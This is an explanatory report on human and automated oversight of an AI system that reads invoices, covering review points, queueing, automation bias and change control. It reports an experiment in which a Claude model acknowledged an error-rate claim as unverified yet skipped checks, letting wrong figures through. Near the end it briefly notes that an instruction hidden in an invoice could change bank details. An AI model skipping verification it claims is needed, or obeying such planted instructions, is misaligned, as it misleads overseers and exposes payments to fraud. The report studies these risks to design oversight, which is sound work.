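The source-matching software scores an extracted amount by adding up four weighted signals. It adds 0.30 if the exact figure appears in the document, 0.40 if the figure appears beside a label such as "Total Due", and 0.15 each for a valid format and a plausible size. A correct reading of $1,480 can score 1.00. If the model returns $1,840 and that figure appears nowhere in the document, the score is only 0.30, regardless of the model's confidence.

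Checks that involve no model can also all miss the same error. Suppose the model overlooks a deposit already paid and returns the invoice's printed total, $1,480, as the amount due. The answer would still get a perfect score, because the figure appears on the page beside the right kind of label, equals the sum of the line items, and matches the purchase order. To catch the error, the company would need to compare the invoice with its record of earlier payments.

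Răduță and colleagues illustrate HALO with a hypothetical insurer and hypothetical figures. They describe the share of errors that escape as the product of the layers' miss rates, which holds only if the layers miss errors independently. They acknowledge that the judging model's errors remain correlated with those of the model it checks.

The actual test covered a simplified version of the source matching and the judging model, using 2,700 responses from older models in which people had marked unsupported statements. Source matching and arithmetic separated sound responses from unsound ones with an AUROC of 0.640. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, used as judges, reached 0.846 and 0.843. Averaging either judge's score with the matching score gave slightly worse results than using the judge alone.

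Source matching did best on text written from structured records, with an AUROC of 0.667, compared with about 0.57 on summaries and answers to questions. The researchers call it a strong detector for structured data and cite an F1 score of 0.776, which combines the share of errors flagged with the share of flags that are right. But their results imply that about 64% of the structured-data responses contained an unsupported statement, so flagging every response would have scored about 0.78.

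This test shows that a check can be highly independent and still less informative than a judging model. It isn't a fair test of the invoice design, though, because writing text from a record is the reverse of extracting a value from a document. The researchers suggest sending an output for review when either signal crosses its own threshold, instead of averaging the scores, but they haven't tested that rule. It would catch errors that only one check can find, but it would also combine the false alarms of both.

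## Where to put human review

Software can flag an invoice as doubtful, but somebody has to decide whether to pay it. Each month, the confidence cut-off flags 2,000 invoices with low scores and the purchase-order match flags another 490, so the invoice team has 2,490 to deal with. The company has to choose where in the process people see an invoice, what they do with it, and what happens when they run out of time.

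A review point is a place in a process where a person must examine an output before it goes further. Companies also use two looser arrangements, which let an output go further even if nobody has examined it.

| Arrangement | What happens if nobody looks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each item | The output waits | A manager approves every payment above $20,000 |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | The output takes effect | A clerk watches the payment run and can stop it |
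| Later sampling | The output has already taken effect | A clerk re-enters 400 paid invoices a month |

Only a step where a person approves each item counts as a review point. Monitoring works best for catching unusual patterns. A clerk watching the payment run might notice 50 payments to one supplier in an hour, but a single payment of $1,840 that should have been $1,480 looks like all the others.

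The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) describes a similar range, from a person approving every action to an agent working alone, with optional audits by staff afterwards. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

Some users move on their own from approving actions to monitoring them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring. However, only 32% of the interruptions supplied missing context or corrections,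 while 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. It is also impossible to tell from the data how many errors the users missed.

### Four places for a review point

Having people approve every item is too expensive for most tasks, so a company needs to place human review just before the points where errors become harder to find or fix.

**Before an action that can't be undone.** IMDA recommends human approval before an agent permanently deletes data, sends a communication or makes a payment. It also recommends approval for unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. In some kinds of work, a rule for irreversible actions affects very few items. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, nearly half of all the actions classified were in software engineering, where people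 can usually undo a change. In accounts payable, every invoice leads to a payment, so the invoice team has to narrow the rule to the payments it could least afford to lose.

One place for human review is just before an output leaves the organisation. In a case COSO calls "The Over-Helpful Copilot", an AI assistant put unpublished product plans into draft customer emails. Such drafts do little harm until somebody sends them, so the company put the review point at the moment of sending. Employees can still draft as freely as before. Monitoring software also flags patterns of sensitive output so that staff can adjust the filters.

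The reviewer must also be able to recognise the problem. In a related COSO example, an assistant put undisclosed financial forecasts into a draft letter to shareholders. The company then blocked all unpublished figures unless the investor relations team, which knows what is public, had validated them. COSO doesn't report how many bad drafts either control stopped.

One place to put human review is **before one output feeds many others**. In the earlier example, the software stored one discount term wrongly, which cost $1,776 over 60 invoices. Checking the term once, before the software stores it, costs $2. Checking all 60 invoices would cost $120, and the clerks would be comparing each invoice with a supplier record that is itself wrong.

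Human review belongs where the source material is still at hand. A clerk who sees the extracted amount next to the scanned invoice can compare the two in seconds. A manager who sees only a list of payments has to find the invoice first, and will probably do that only if the amount looks odd, which a confident error doesn't.

### Why one check at the end can be too late

Many processes have a single approval just before the final step, because that is where the money moves. Suppose the invoice process works like this:

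1. The model reads the amount and the payment terms from each invoice.
2. Software stores the terms in the supplier's record, schedules the payment and emails the supplier the amount and date.
3. A model summarises the month's payments by supplier, and a manager approves the summary before the bank receives the payment file.

In step 1, the model reads $1,480 as $1,840. By step 3, that invoice is one of twelve from the same supplier, and the manager sees only the line "12 invoices, $18,360". The correct total is $18,000. The 2% difference is well within normal monthly variation, so the manager has no reason to question the total and would have to open all twelve invoices to find the error.

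Even a manager who found the error could repair only part of the damage. The payment hasn't gone out, so the company can correct the amount. But the supplier already has an email promising $1,840, and if the model also misread the terms, the software may have applied the wrong terms to other invoices.

A review between steps 1 and 2 avoids both problems, because the clerk has the page on screen and nothing has happened yet. The final approval is still worth keeping to catch later errors, such as a payment that the software schedules twice, but the manager's signature shouldn't count as evidence that the model read 10,000 invoices correctly.

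### Approving an output or redoing the work

At the same review point, one reviewer might read the model's answer and approve it if it seems reasonable, while another might redo the task from the source material without relying on that answer. Auditors call the second approach re-performance. COSO describes human review as ranging from full re-performance to risk-based sampling.

For financial reporting, COSO uses this difference to define reliance on AI. Reliance occurs when management depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control is well designed or works in practice. COSO gives two examples involving journal entries, the individual records that make up a company's accounts:

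- Reliance: the AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management reviews and approves the posting using only the AI's output.
- No reliance: the AI suggests matches, but the person responsible for the control redoes the matching for all or a sample of the items, and documents the review and approval.

Both processes end with a human signature. In the reliance example, though, the signature adds no information about whether the match is right. If the model has paired an entry with the wrong document, the manager sees a completed match and approves it.

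COSO therefore asks a company to keep the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting where it relies on generative AI, and accepts proportionately less where it does not.

| | Approval based on the model's output | Re-performance |
|---|---|---|
| What the conclusion depends on | The model working correctly | The person's own work |
| What COSO asks for | The prompt, settings and model version; the reasons for the sample; how staff resolved exceptions; enough records to show that the control worked | The documented review and approval |
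| What else would help an auditor | Test results for that model version | The person's own answer, saved before the model's answer appeared, and the source document used |

COSO's distinction between the two is lenient about sampling. If a clerk redoes 400 of 8,000 matches, the company still relies on the model for the other 7,600, with only an estimate of its error rate to support them. That estimate applies to the model version and prompt in use when the clerk drew the sample. A company that re-performs only a sample should therefore also keep the version and settings records.

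IMDA suggests that people approving high-risk actions give a written justification. This helps only if the justification cites evidence from outside the model, such as "agrees with purchase order 4471", rather than just saying "amount looks correct". COSO recommends that companies separate the people who can change the AI's settings from those who approve its outputs, so that nobody can loosen a control and then sign off the results.

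Re-performing everything would cost the invoice team $5 per invoice and make the model pointless. The team can instead re-perform the monthly sample and the payments above $20,000, and have clerks compare the flagged invoices with the scanned page. Reviewers may still miss errors at any of these points.

### Choosing what to review when time is short

Reviewers often have time for only some of the flagged items. The obvious order is to start with the outputs most likely to be wrong, but Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this can waste their time. A reviewer may be unable to fix a very suspicious answer, while a less suspicious one may need only a glance at a table. They rank each output by

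review value = *r* × *c* × *h* / *q*,

where *r* is the estimated chance that the output is wrong, *c* is how readily a reviewer could repair it, *h* is the impact of the error and *q* is the cost of the review. These are close to the quantities in the earlier formula for deciding whether a check pays, but here they put items in order. Three invented invoices show the effect:

| Problem | *r* | *c* | *h* | *q* | Expected loss if nobody reviews it | Review value |
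|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint digit, but the page is legible | 0.3 | 0.9 | $200 | $2 | $60 | 27 |
| Total hidden by a stamp | 0.6 | 0.1 | $200 | $2 | $120 | 6 |
| Price depends on a disputed contract | 0.3 | 0.1 | $5,000 | $20 | $1,500 | 7.5 |

Ranking by review value puts the faint digit ahead of the stamped invoice, even though the invoice is riskier, because a clerk can settle the digit immediately.

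Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were correct, and the researchers had planted errors in the other half, such as a changed number or a claim that went beyond what the source supports. A reviewer who could check 20% of the answers would see 144. Since 360 were wrong, even a perfect ranking would have left 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed.

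| Result at a 20% budget | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers left unreviewed | 0.605 | 0.600 |
| Share of wrong answers left unrepaired | 0.881 | 0.716 |
| Share of total severity left unreviewed | 0.549 | 0.668 |

Almost all the answers that each ranking selected for review were wrong, so neither ranking was much better than the other at finding errors. But the evidence supplied a definite correction for about 102 of the answers chosen by review value, compared with about 43 of those chosen by risk.

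Ranking by review value also left more of the severe errors unreviewed. In one run, it sent 93% of the changed numbers to review but none of the 60 overstretched claims, which the researchers had rated as twice as serious and much harder to repair. Similarly, the disputed contract in the invoice example accounts for most of the expected loss but ranks well below a faint digit.

The test also favours the method in several ways. The errors were artificial and far more common than in most office work. The gap between the two rankings was smaller when only 5% of the answers were wrong, with 0.632 and 0.551 of the errors left unrepaired. No human reviewers took part. Instead, fixed rules always counted changed numbers as repaired and never counted overstretched claims. The review-value ranking used repairability ratings that the researchers had set by hand for the same types of error, so some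 of its advantage was built in. When they raised the ratings behind the repairability score by 0.2, it did slightly worse than the risk ranking.

The test's definition of repair is also too narrow for payments, because it excludes blocking a wrong answer that the reviewer can't correct. A clerk who can't read the total under a stamp can still prevent the loss by holding the payment and asking the supplier. The invoice team should set *c* according to whether a review can prevent the harm, not whether the clerk can supply the right number. It should also reserve some review time for the largest possible losses, whatever their rank.

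Any such ranking is only as good as its estimate of *r*. In a test on financial questions, reviewing the 20% of answers with the weakest output signals caught only 7% to 25% of the confident errors (*Confidently Wrong* (2026)). Reviewing a random 20% would catch about 20%.

### When the queue outgrows the staff

If each check takes four minutes, the 2,490 flagged invoices need 166 hours of review a month, and the company's two clerks have 200 hours between them. That is enough to check them all, but waiting times rise much faster than the workload. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies a standard result from queueing theory to human review of AI drafts. If *ρ* is the share of the reviewers' time that the work takes up, the average wait is proportional to *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*), provided the checks themselves don't change.

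| Invoices a month | Review hours needed | *ρ* | Average wait compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 166 | 83% | The same |
| 11,000 | 183 | 91% | 2.1 times as long |
| 12,000 | 199 | 99.6% | 51 times as long |
| 12,500 | 208 | 104% | Grows without limit |

These are long-run averages, so a busy month wouldn't reach the full delay at once. A worse model has the same effect as more invoices because it sends a larger share of them to review.

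In practice, queues often don't grow like this, because people start letting items through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked for twice as many completed code changes per engineer. The number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to review. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

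The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence that the lighter review did no great harm. But that measure misses errors nobody noticed, and He and colleagues studied only one company. Developers can also usually undo a faulty change more easily than a finance team can recover a payment.

Reviewers who do this aren't necessarily careless. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one draft delays all those behind it, so a reviewer who wants to minimise total costs checks only drafts above a certain risk threshold, which rises with congestion. In one of their calculations, risky drafts became more common and the threshold rose from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so more drafts went unchecked while more of them were wrong.

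Hiring more reviewers helps only for a time if the work keeps growing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff postpones the overload by 2.6 years. The alternative is to restrict what comes in, as the preprint site arXiv did in 2026 when it limited each person to two submissions a month. Naito's argument is theoretical and concerns bodies such as patent offices, which anyone can send work to. A company has more control over its workload, so the invoice team can wait to add new suppliers to the model's work until the reviewers have time for the extra exceptions.

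A team can also check whether the model saves time once review is included. Under Bartolucci and Vivo's condition, AI relieves an overloaded team only if review time plus expected rework time is less than the time to do the task by hand. Say a lawyer takes 60 minutes to summarise a contract or 45 to check the model's summary, and one in ten checked summaries later needs three hours of correction. The AI route then takes an average of 45 + 0.1 × 180 = 63 minutes, three more than working by hand, so the queue gets longer.

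When the review queue overflows, the system should hold the unreviewed items. IMDA recommends that software deny an agent's action by default if the human supervisors are unreachable. A rule that releases invoices after 48 hours without review would replace approval with monitoring during the busiest weeks, without anyone having decided to accept the extra errors.

Holding items for review can delay work. In one of COSO's examples, a wrong currency setting caused a reconciliation system to flag many valid matches as exceptions at the end of the month, and the accounts closed two days late. But the delay was visible, and the company fixed the setting. COSO recommends tracking the size of the exceptions queue and how long items stay in it, which would give an earlier warning.

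Checking a low-score invoice costs $2 and prevents an average loss of $12.60, so holding the invoice for review is better than releasing it unchecked if the delay costs less than $10.60. A few days' delay costs less than that for most invoices, but it may cost more when a 2% discount is about to expire, since the discount on a $1,480 invoice is worth $29.60. Clerks should check those invoices first. At 12,500 invoices a month, the invoice team would be about 112 checks short. Releasing 112 low-score invoices unchecked would cost about $1,400 a month on average, while checking them on overtime at double pay would cost about $450. If the company still prefers to review less, it can lower the confidence cut-off, but someone with the authority to accept the additional errors should approve that change.

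## Whether human reviewers catch confident errors

The cost estimates for human review assume that clerks catch 70% of the errors they review. At that rate, each month they approve 54 of the 180 wrong invoices among the 2,000 in the low-score queue. The 70% is invented, and the real catch rate at a company that has never measured it could be very different.

| Share of the 180 errors that clerks catch | Errors they approve each month | Loss at $200 each |
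|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | $3,600 |
| 70% | 54 | $10,800 |
| 50% | 90 | $18,000 |
| 30% | 126 | $25,200 |

The automated checks depend on the same clerks. The purchase-order match flags 96 of the 120 errors above the cut-off, but a flag prevents a loss only if the clerk who opens the invoice agrees that something is wrong. If clerks also approve 30% of those 96, another 29 wrong payments go out. With the 54 from the queue and the 24 that the match never flagged, the total is 107 wrong payments a month.

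Reviewing the low-score queue is worthwhile even if the clerks are poor at it. In that queue, 9% of the invoices are wrong and each missed error loses $200, so a $2 check pays for itself if clerks catch more than 11% of the errors. Among the auto-accepted invoices, where only 1.5% are wrong, clerks would have to catch more than 67%. The catch rate therefore matters most where errors are rare, which is also where people tend to miss a larger share of them.

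### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors and omission errors. A clerk makes a commission error by approving the model's figure of $1,840 when the scanned invoice shows $1,480. A person makes an omission error by failing to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, if the software flags the invoice amount as doubtful but not the payment terms, the clerk may check the amount and never read the terms.

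*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a simulated suggestion that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

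These figures are a poor guide to everyday practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap reflects the help that radiologists got from the right ones. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

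Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied omission errors with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Ten readers from the UK's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with the tool. On the 14 cancer cases that the tool failed to mark, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second on those images.

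The readers handled false warnings better. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. A confident error resembles the unmarked cancers because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. However, the test contained many more AI errors than normal screening would. Every reader also used the tool in the second round, so practice may have affected the results.

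### Wrong advice from language models

Trials with language models have found similar effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. Its 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Their diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points.

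NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of those in the flawed group may never have seen the errors. All participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They were still susceptible to the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

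Skill at the task may offer more protection. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either right or wrong. Junior residents recommended the right next step for 77.3% of patients when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The rate for senior residents fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%. Senior residents' median confidence in the estimate also dropped more when it was wrong, from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, compared with 4 to 3 for junior residents.

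This seems to conflict with the mammography study, in which even very experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy. These errors may have been easier to see, because the wrong risk estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points and the report described the relevant findings in words. An invoice clerk also has the evidence in writing, but two swapped digits are much harder to notice than a risk of 80% for a harmless lump.

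### Evidence that people and AI work well together

Much larger trials have shown benefits from AI support. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, which would include many of those missed, were no more common with AI support. In a trial of colonoscopies, AI support raised the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths from 40.4% to 54.8%.

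These trials measured the combined performance of doctors and a system that is usually right. They didn't measure how many of the system's errors the doctors caught, and average results can improve even if reviewers miss most of those errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a right decision much more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy below its level without AI.

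A trial in live clinics provides some evidence that doctors don't just copy AI-written reports. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that interviewed patients and wrote a report for the specialist they were about to see. The trial involved 111 specialists and 2,069 patients. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the specialists' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from their notes on other patients, which the researchers take as evidence that specialists didn't copy from the reports. But the specialists spent an average of only 15 seconds on each report, so they may not have relied on it much, and the trial didn't test whether they would catch an error.

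Reviewers can also trust a model too little. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult diagnostic cases, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. A company should therefore count the correct readings its clerks overrule as well as the errors they catch.

### Why rare errors are harder to spot

A clerk working through the low-score queue finds an error in about one of every 11 invoices. If the clerk reviewed the auto-accepted invoices, it would be one in 67, or one in 333 with a better model that made errors on only 0.3% of invoices. After a few hundred correct readings, most people expect the next one to be correct too, and look less closely. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School, as saying that people reading medical images similarly miss more cases of a disease as it becomes rarer. In the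 experiments with wrong advice, roughly 30% to 50% of the test cases contained it, so people in an office with a 1.5% error rate may well catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did.

Checking less when errors are rare can be a sensible way to save time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of a missed error. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

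1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*),

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find one. Let *q* be the share of drafts with an error, *c* the cost of a missed error in minutes, and *R* the time it takes to repair an error. Checking then pays only if *q* is above

*q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*),

and the best time to spend on each draft is *κ* × ln(*q*/*q*†).

In Lijo's example, *κ* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so *q*† is about 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, and about 4 minutes if 2% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished drafts still contain an error. In this model, better AI shortens the review but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worth the reviewer's time.

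The calculation requires the reviewer to know the error rate. If the reviewer underestimates it tenfold and the true rate is well above *q*†, ten times as many errors survive. In the example, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors result in a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes, so it is safer to overestimate the rate than to underestimate it.

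Lijo tested this prediction on AI models, not on people. In every session, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs containing nine figures each. It could look up the source data one line at a time, and under its instructions each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. The true error rate was 30%. When Lijo told the model this rate, it made at least one lookup in all 40 reviews and let no wrong figure through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

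The model missed the error only when it hadn't looked up a line that exposed it. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the track record as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing.

The experiment involved one model following costs written into its instructions, so it is not evidence about how clerks behave. It does suggest an easy precaution, which is to tell clerks the error rate for the invoices they review. If a manager tells the invoice team that the model is 97% accurate, the clerks will expect errors on 3% of invoices, but the rate in their queue is 9%.

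### Deciding before seeing the output

A common proposal is for reviewers to reach their own answer before they see the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test of this with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases. When they made their own rating first, they changed a correct rating to match the AI's wrong one in 33.9%.

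The two percentages measure slightly different behaviour, but deciding first offered little protection. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, the radiologist who led the study, still recommends it as the easiest protection available.

Deciding first should work better if reviewers can't change their answers afterwards. Clerks could read each invoice without seeing the model's values, and software could send any disagreement to a second clerk. At $5 an invoice instead of $2, this would add $6,000 a month for the low-score queue. To pay for itself, it would have to prevent at least 30 more errors, which means catching about 87% of the 180 errors instead of 70%. That is plausible for two short values on a legible page, but for a contract summary, deciding first means writing the whole summary by hand.

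### Highlighting doubtful outputs

The evidence is better for showing reviewers which outputs to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six cases with or without such a cue. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The cue showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average judgment of three other models. Physicians who saw the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

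The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the general accuracy figure and how much from the traffic light. The light also depends on the other models detecting the error. If all three share the first model's mistake, the reviewer sees a green light on a wrong answer, which is worse than no light. The inserted errors may also have been easier for those models to detect than a model's own mistakes.

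Showing reviewers where an answer came from may also help. In the study with six radiologists, the researchers later added heatmaps of the image areas that influenced the AI. The share of cases in which radiologists followed the wrong rating fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI's rating came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. But every radiologist used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can raise trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. For invoices, the software could mark where on the scanned page the model read each value.

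Highlighting also takes reviewers' time. In the British eye-tracking study, readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Marks on some items may make people look less carefully at the others, as with the unmarked cancers. If the software highlights a doubtful amount, the clerk should still have to confirm the payment terms separately.

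### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A company can estimate what share of errors its clerks catch by adding invoices with known errors to the queue. Suppose it plants 100 in a month and the clerks catch 70. Their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 79%. If they also correct 126 genuine errors, the best estimate of the total number of genuine errors is 126/0.7, or 180, so about 54 got through. Without the planted errors, the company would know only about the 126 and might conclude that the clerks had caught every error.

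*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. The reviewers were judging whole scientific papers, which is much harder than comparing two numbers, so the result doesn't predict how well clerks would do. But it shows why a company shouldn't assume that experts who read a document will notice an error in it.

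The extra checks cost $200 a month, and someone must also prepare the invoices and make sure that none of the wrong values reaches the payment run. Planting 100 errors also raises the error rate in the queue from 9% to about 13%, which may make clerks more alert than usual and so affect the result. Planting fewer would disturb the work less but give a less precise estimate. As in tests of automated checkers, the errors should be ones the model has made. The company should also plant some correct but unusual invoices to see how often clerks overrule a correct reading.

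The clerks should know that planted errors exist, but not which invoices contain them. If managers use the results to punish individuals, clerks have a reason to reject anything slightly unusual, which would raise the catch rate and fill the queue with false alarms.

### Rotation and time limits

The case for rotating reviewers or limiting their hours rests mostly on general findings about attention. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, and van Zyl reports that automation bias is more common under time pressure. Shorter review sessions would probably help, but these findings don't show how long a session should be or how many more errors reviewers would catch.

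The time lost to breaks is easier to calculate. A ten-minute break every hour would cut the two clerks' reviewing time from 200 hours a month to about 167, barely more than the 166 that review takes. The average wait would be about 50 times as long, by the queueing formula used earlier. The company would have to hire someone or send fewer invoices to review.

A minimum time per invoice is easier to introduce, because software can disable the approval button for a few seconds, but clerks can wait without looking at the invoice. Very short review times are more useful as a warning sign, which the company can compare with the share of planted errors that clerks catch.

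### Errors that passed two organisations

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by Deloitte on the automated system it uses to penalise jobseekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited works that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte had agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. A corrected version disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system, but Deloitte didn't say whether AI had caused the errors. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

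Neither Deloitte nor its client caught the invented sources. Rudge noticed them quickly because one was a book supposedly by a colleague, and he had never heard of it. A reviewer who didn't know the colleague's work would have seen an ordinary footnote. Looking up every reference would have exposed the invented works within hours and requires no expertise in the subject, but a reviewer asked only whether a report reads well has no reason to do it.

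### What oversight rules can achieve

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and help legitimise flawed systems, while front-line staff take the blame for errors. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

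Imperfect review may still be better than none. Clerks who catch 70% of the errors in the low-score queue still stop 126 wrong payments a month. A person with authority over the system can also stop it when something goes badly wrong, even if they miss many individual errors. Poor catch rates could be a reason to improve oversight, and Green doesn't propose removing people from decisions.

But this reply compares review with no review, while Green's concern is that the promise of review persuades organisations to adopt a system they would otherwise reject. The earlier invoice comparison shows how that could happen. The model with checks cost $3.80 an invoice, assuming the checks catch 70% of errors. If the checks catch only 30%, it costs $6.20, which is more than the $5 for error-free manual entry. A company that never tested the 70% assumption would have approved the model because it expected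 the checks to catch more errors than they did.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). Reading supplier invoices isn't listed as high-risk. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

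The article doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require companies to measure one. It requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but this gives less protection than it appears to, since the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on AI and still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. A company would get better evidence of effective oversight by planting errors in its own review queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

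## Controlling changes to prompts, models and data sources

The invoice model's error rate, its confidence cut-off and the clerks' catch rate all apply to one set-up. If someone rewords the prompt or the vendor replaces the model, those figures may no longer hold, even though payments go out as before. A governed configuration is any setting that shapes the outputs and that the company versions, approves and can reverse. COSO recommends a version history, an approval process and a rollback plan for prompts, connections to data sources and the rules that transform data. It also recommends putting models under change management.

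### Small changes that cause no visible failure

| Setting | A small change | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The team moves to a version that reads scans better | It returns the subtotal more often |
| System prompt (standing instructions for every request) | Someone adds "keep answers short" | "2% discount within 10 days, otherwise 30 days" becomes "30 days" |
| User prompt template (the text around each invoice) | "Amount due" becomes "total" | The model ignores deposits already paid |
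| Sampling settings | Someone raises the temperature, which controls the element of chance | Readings of smudged invoices vary more |
| Retrieval sources and index (the documents the software searches, and its catalogue of them) | Someone rebuilds the index from an old folder | The model applies expired discounts |
| Tools and permissions | An administrator lets the model's account edit supplier records, to fix one address | An instruction hidden in an invoice can change bank details |
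| Threshold | The cut-off falls from 90% to 88% | More invoices skip review |
| Filters | A filter strips page footers to save money | Payment terms printed there disappear |

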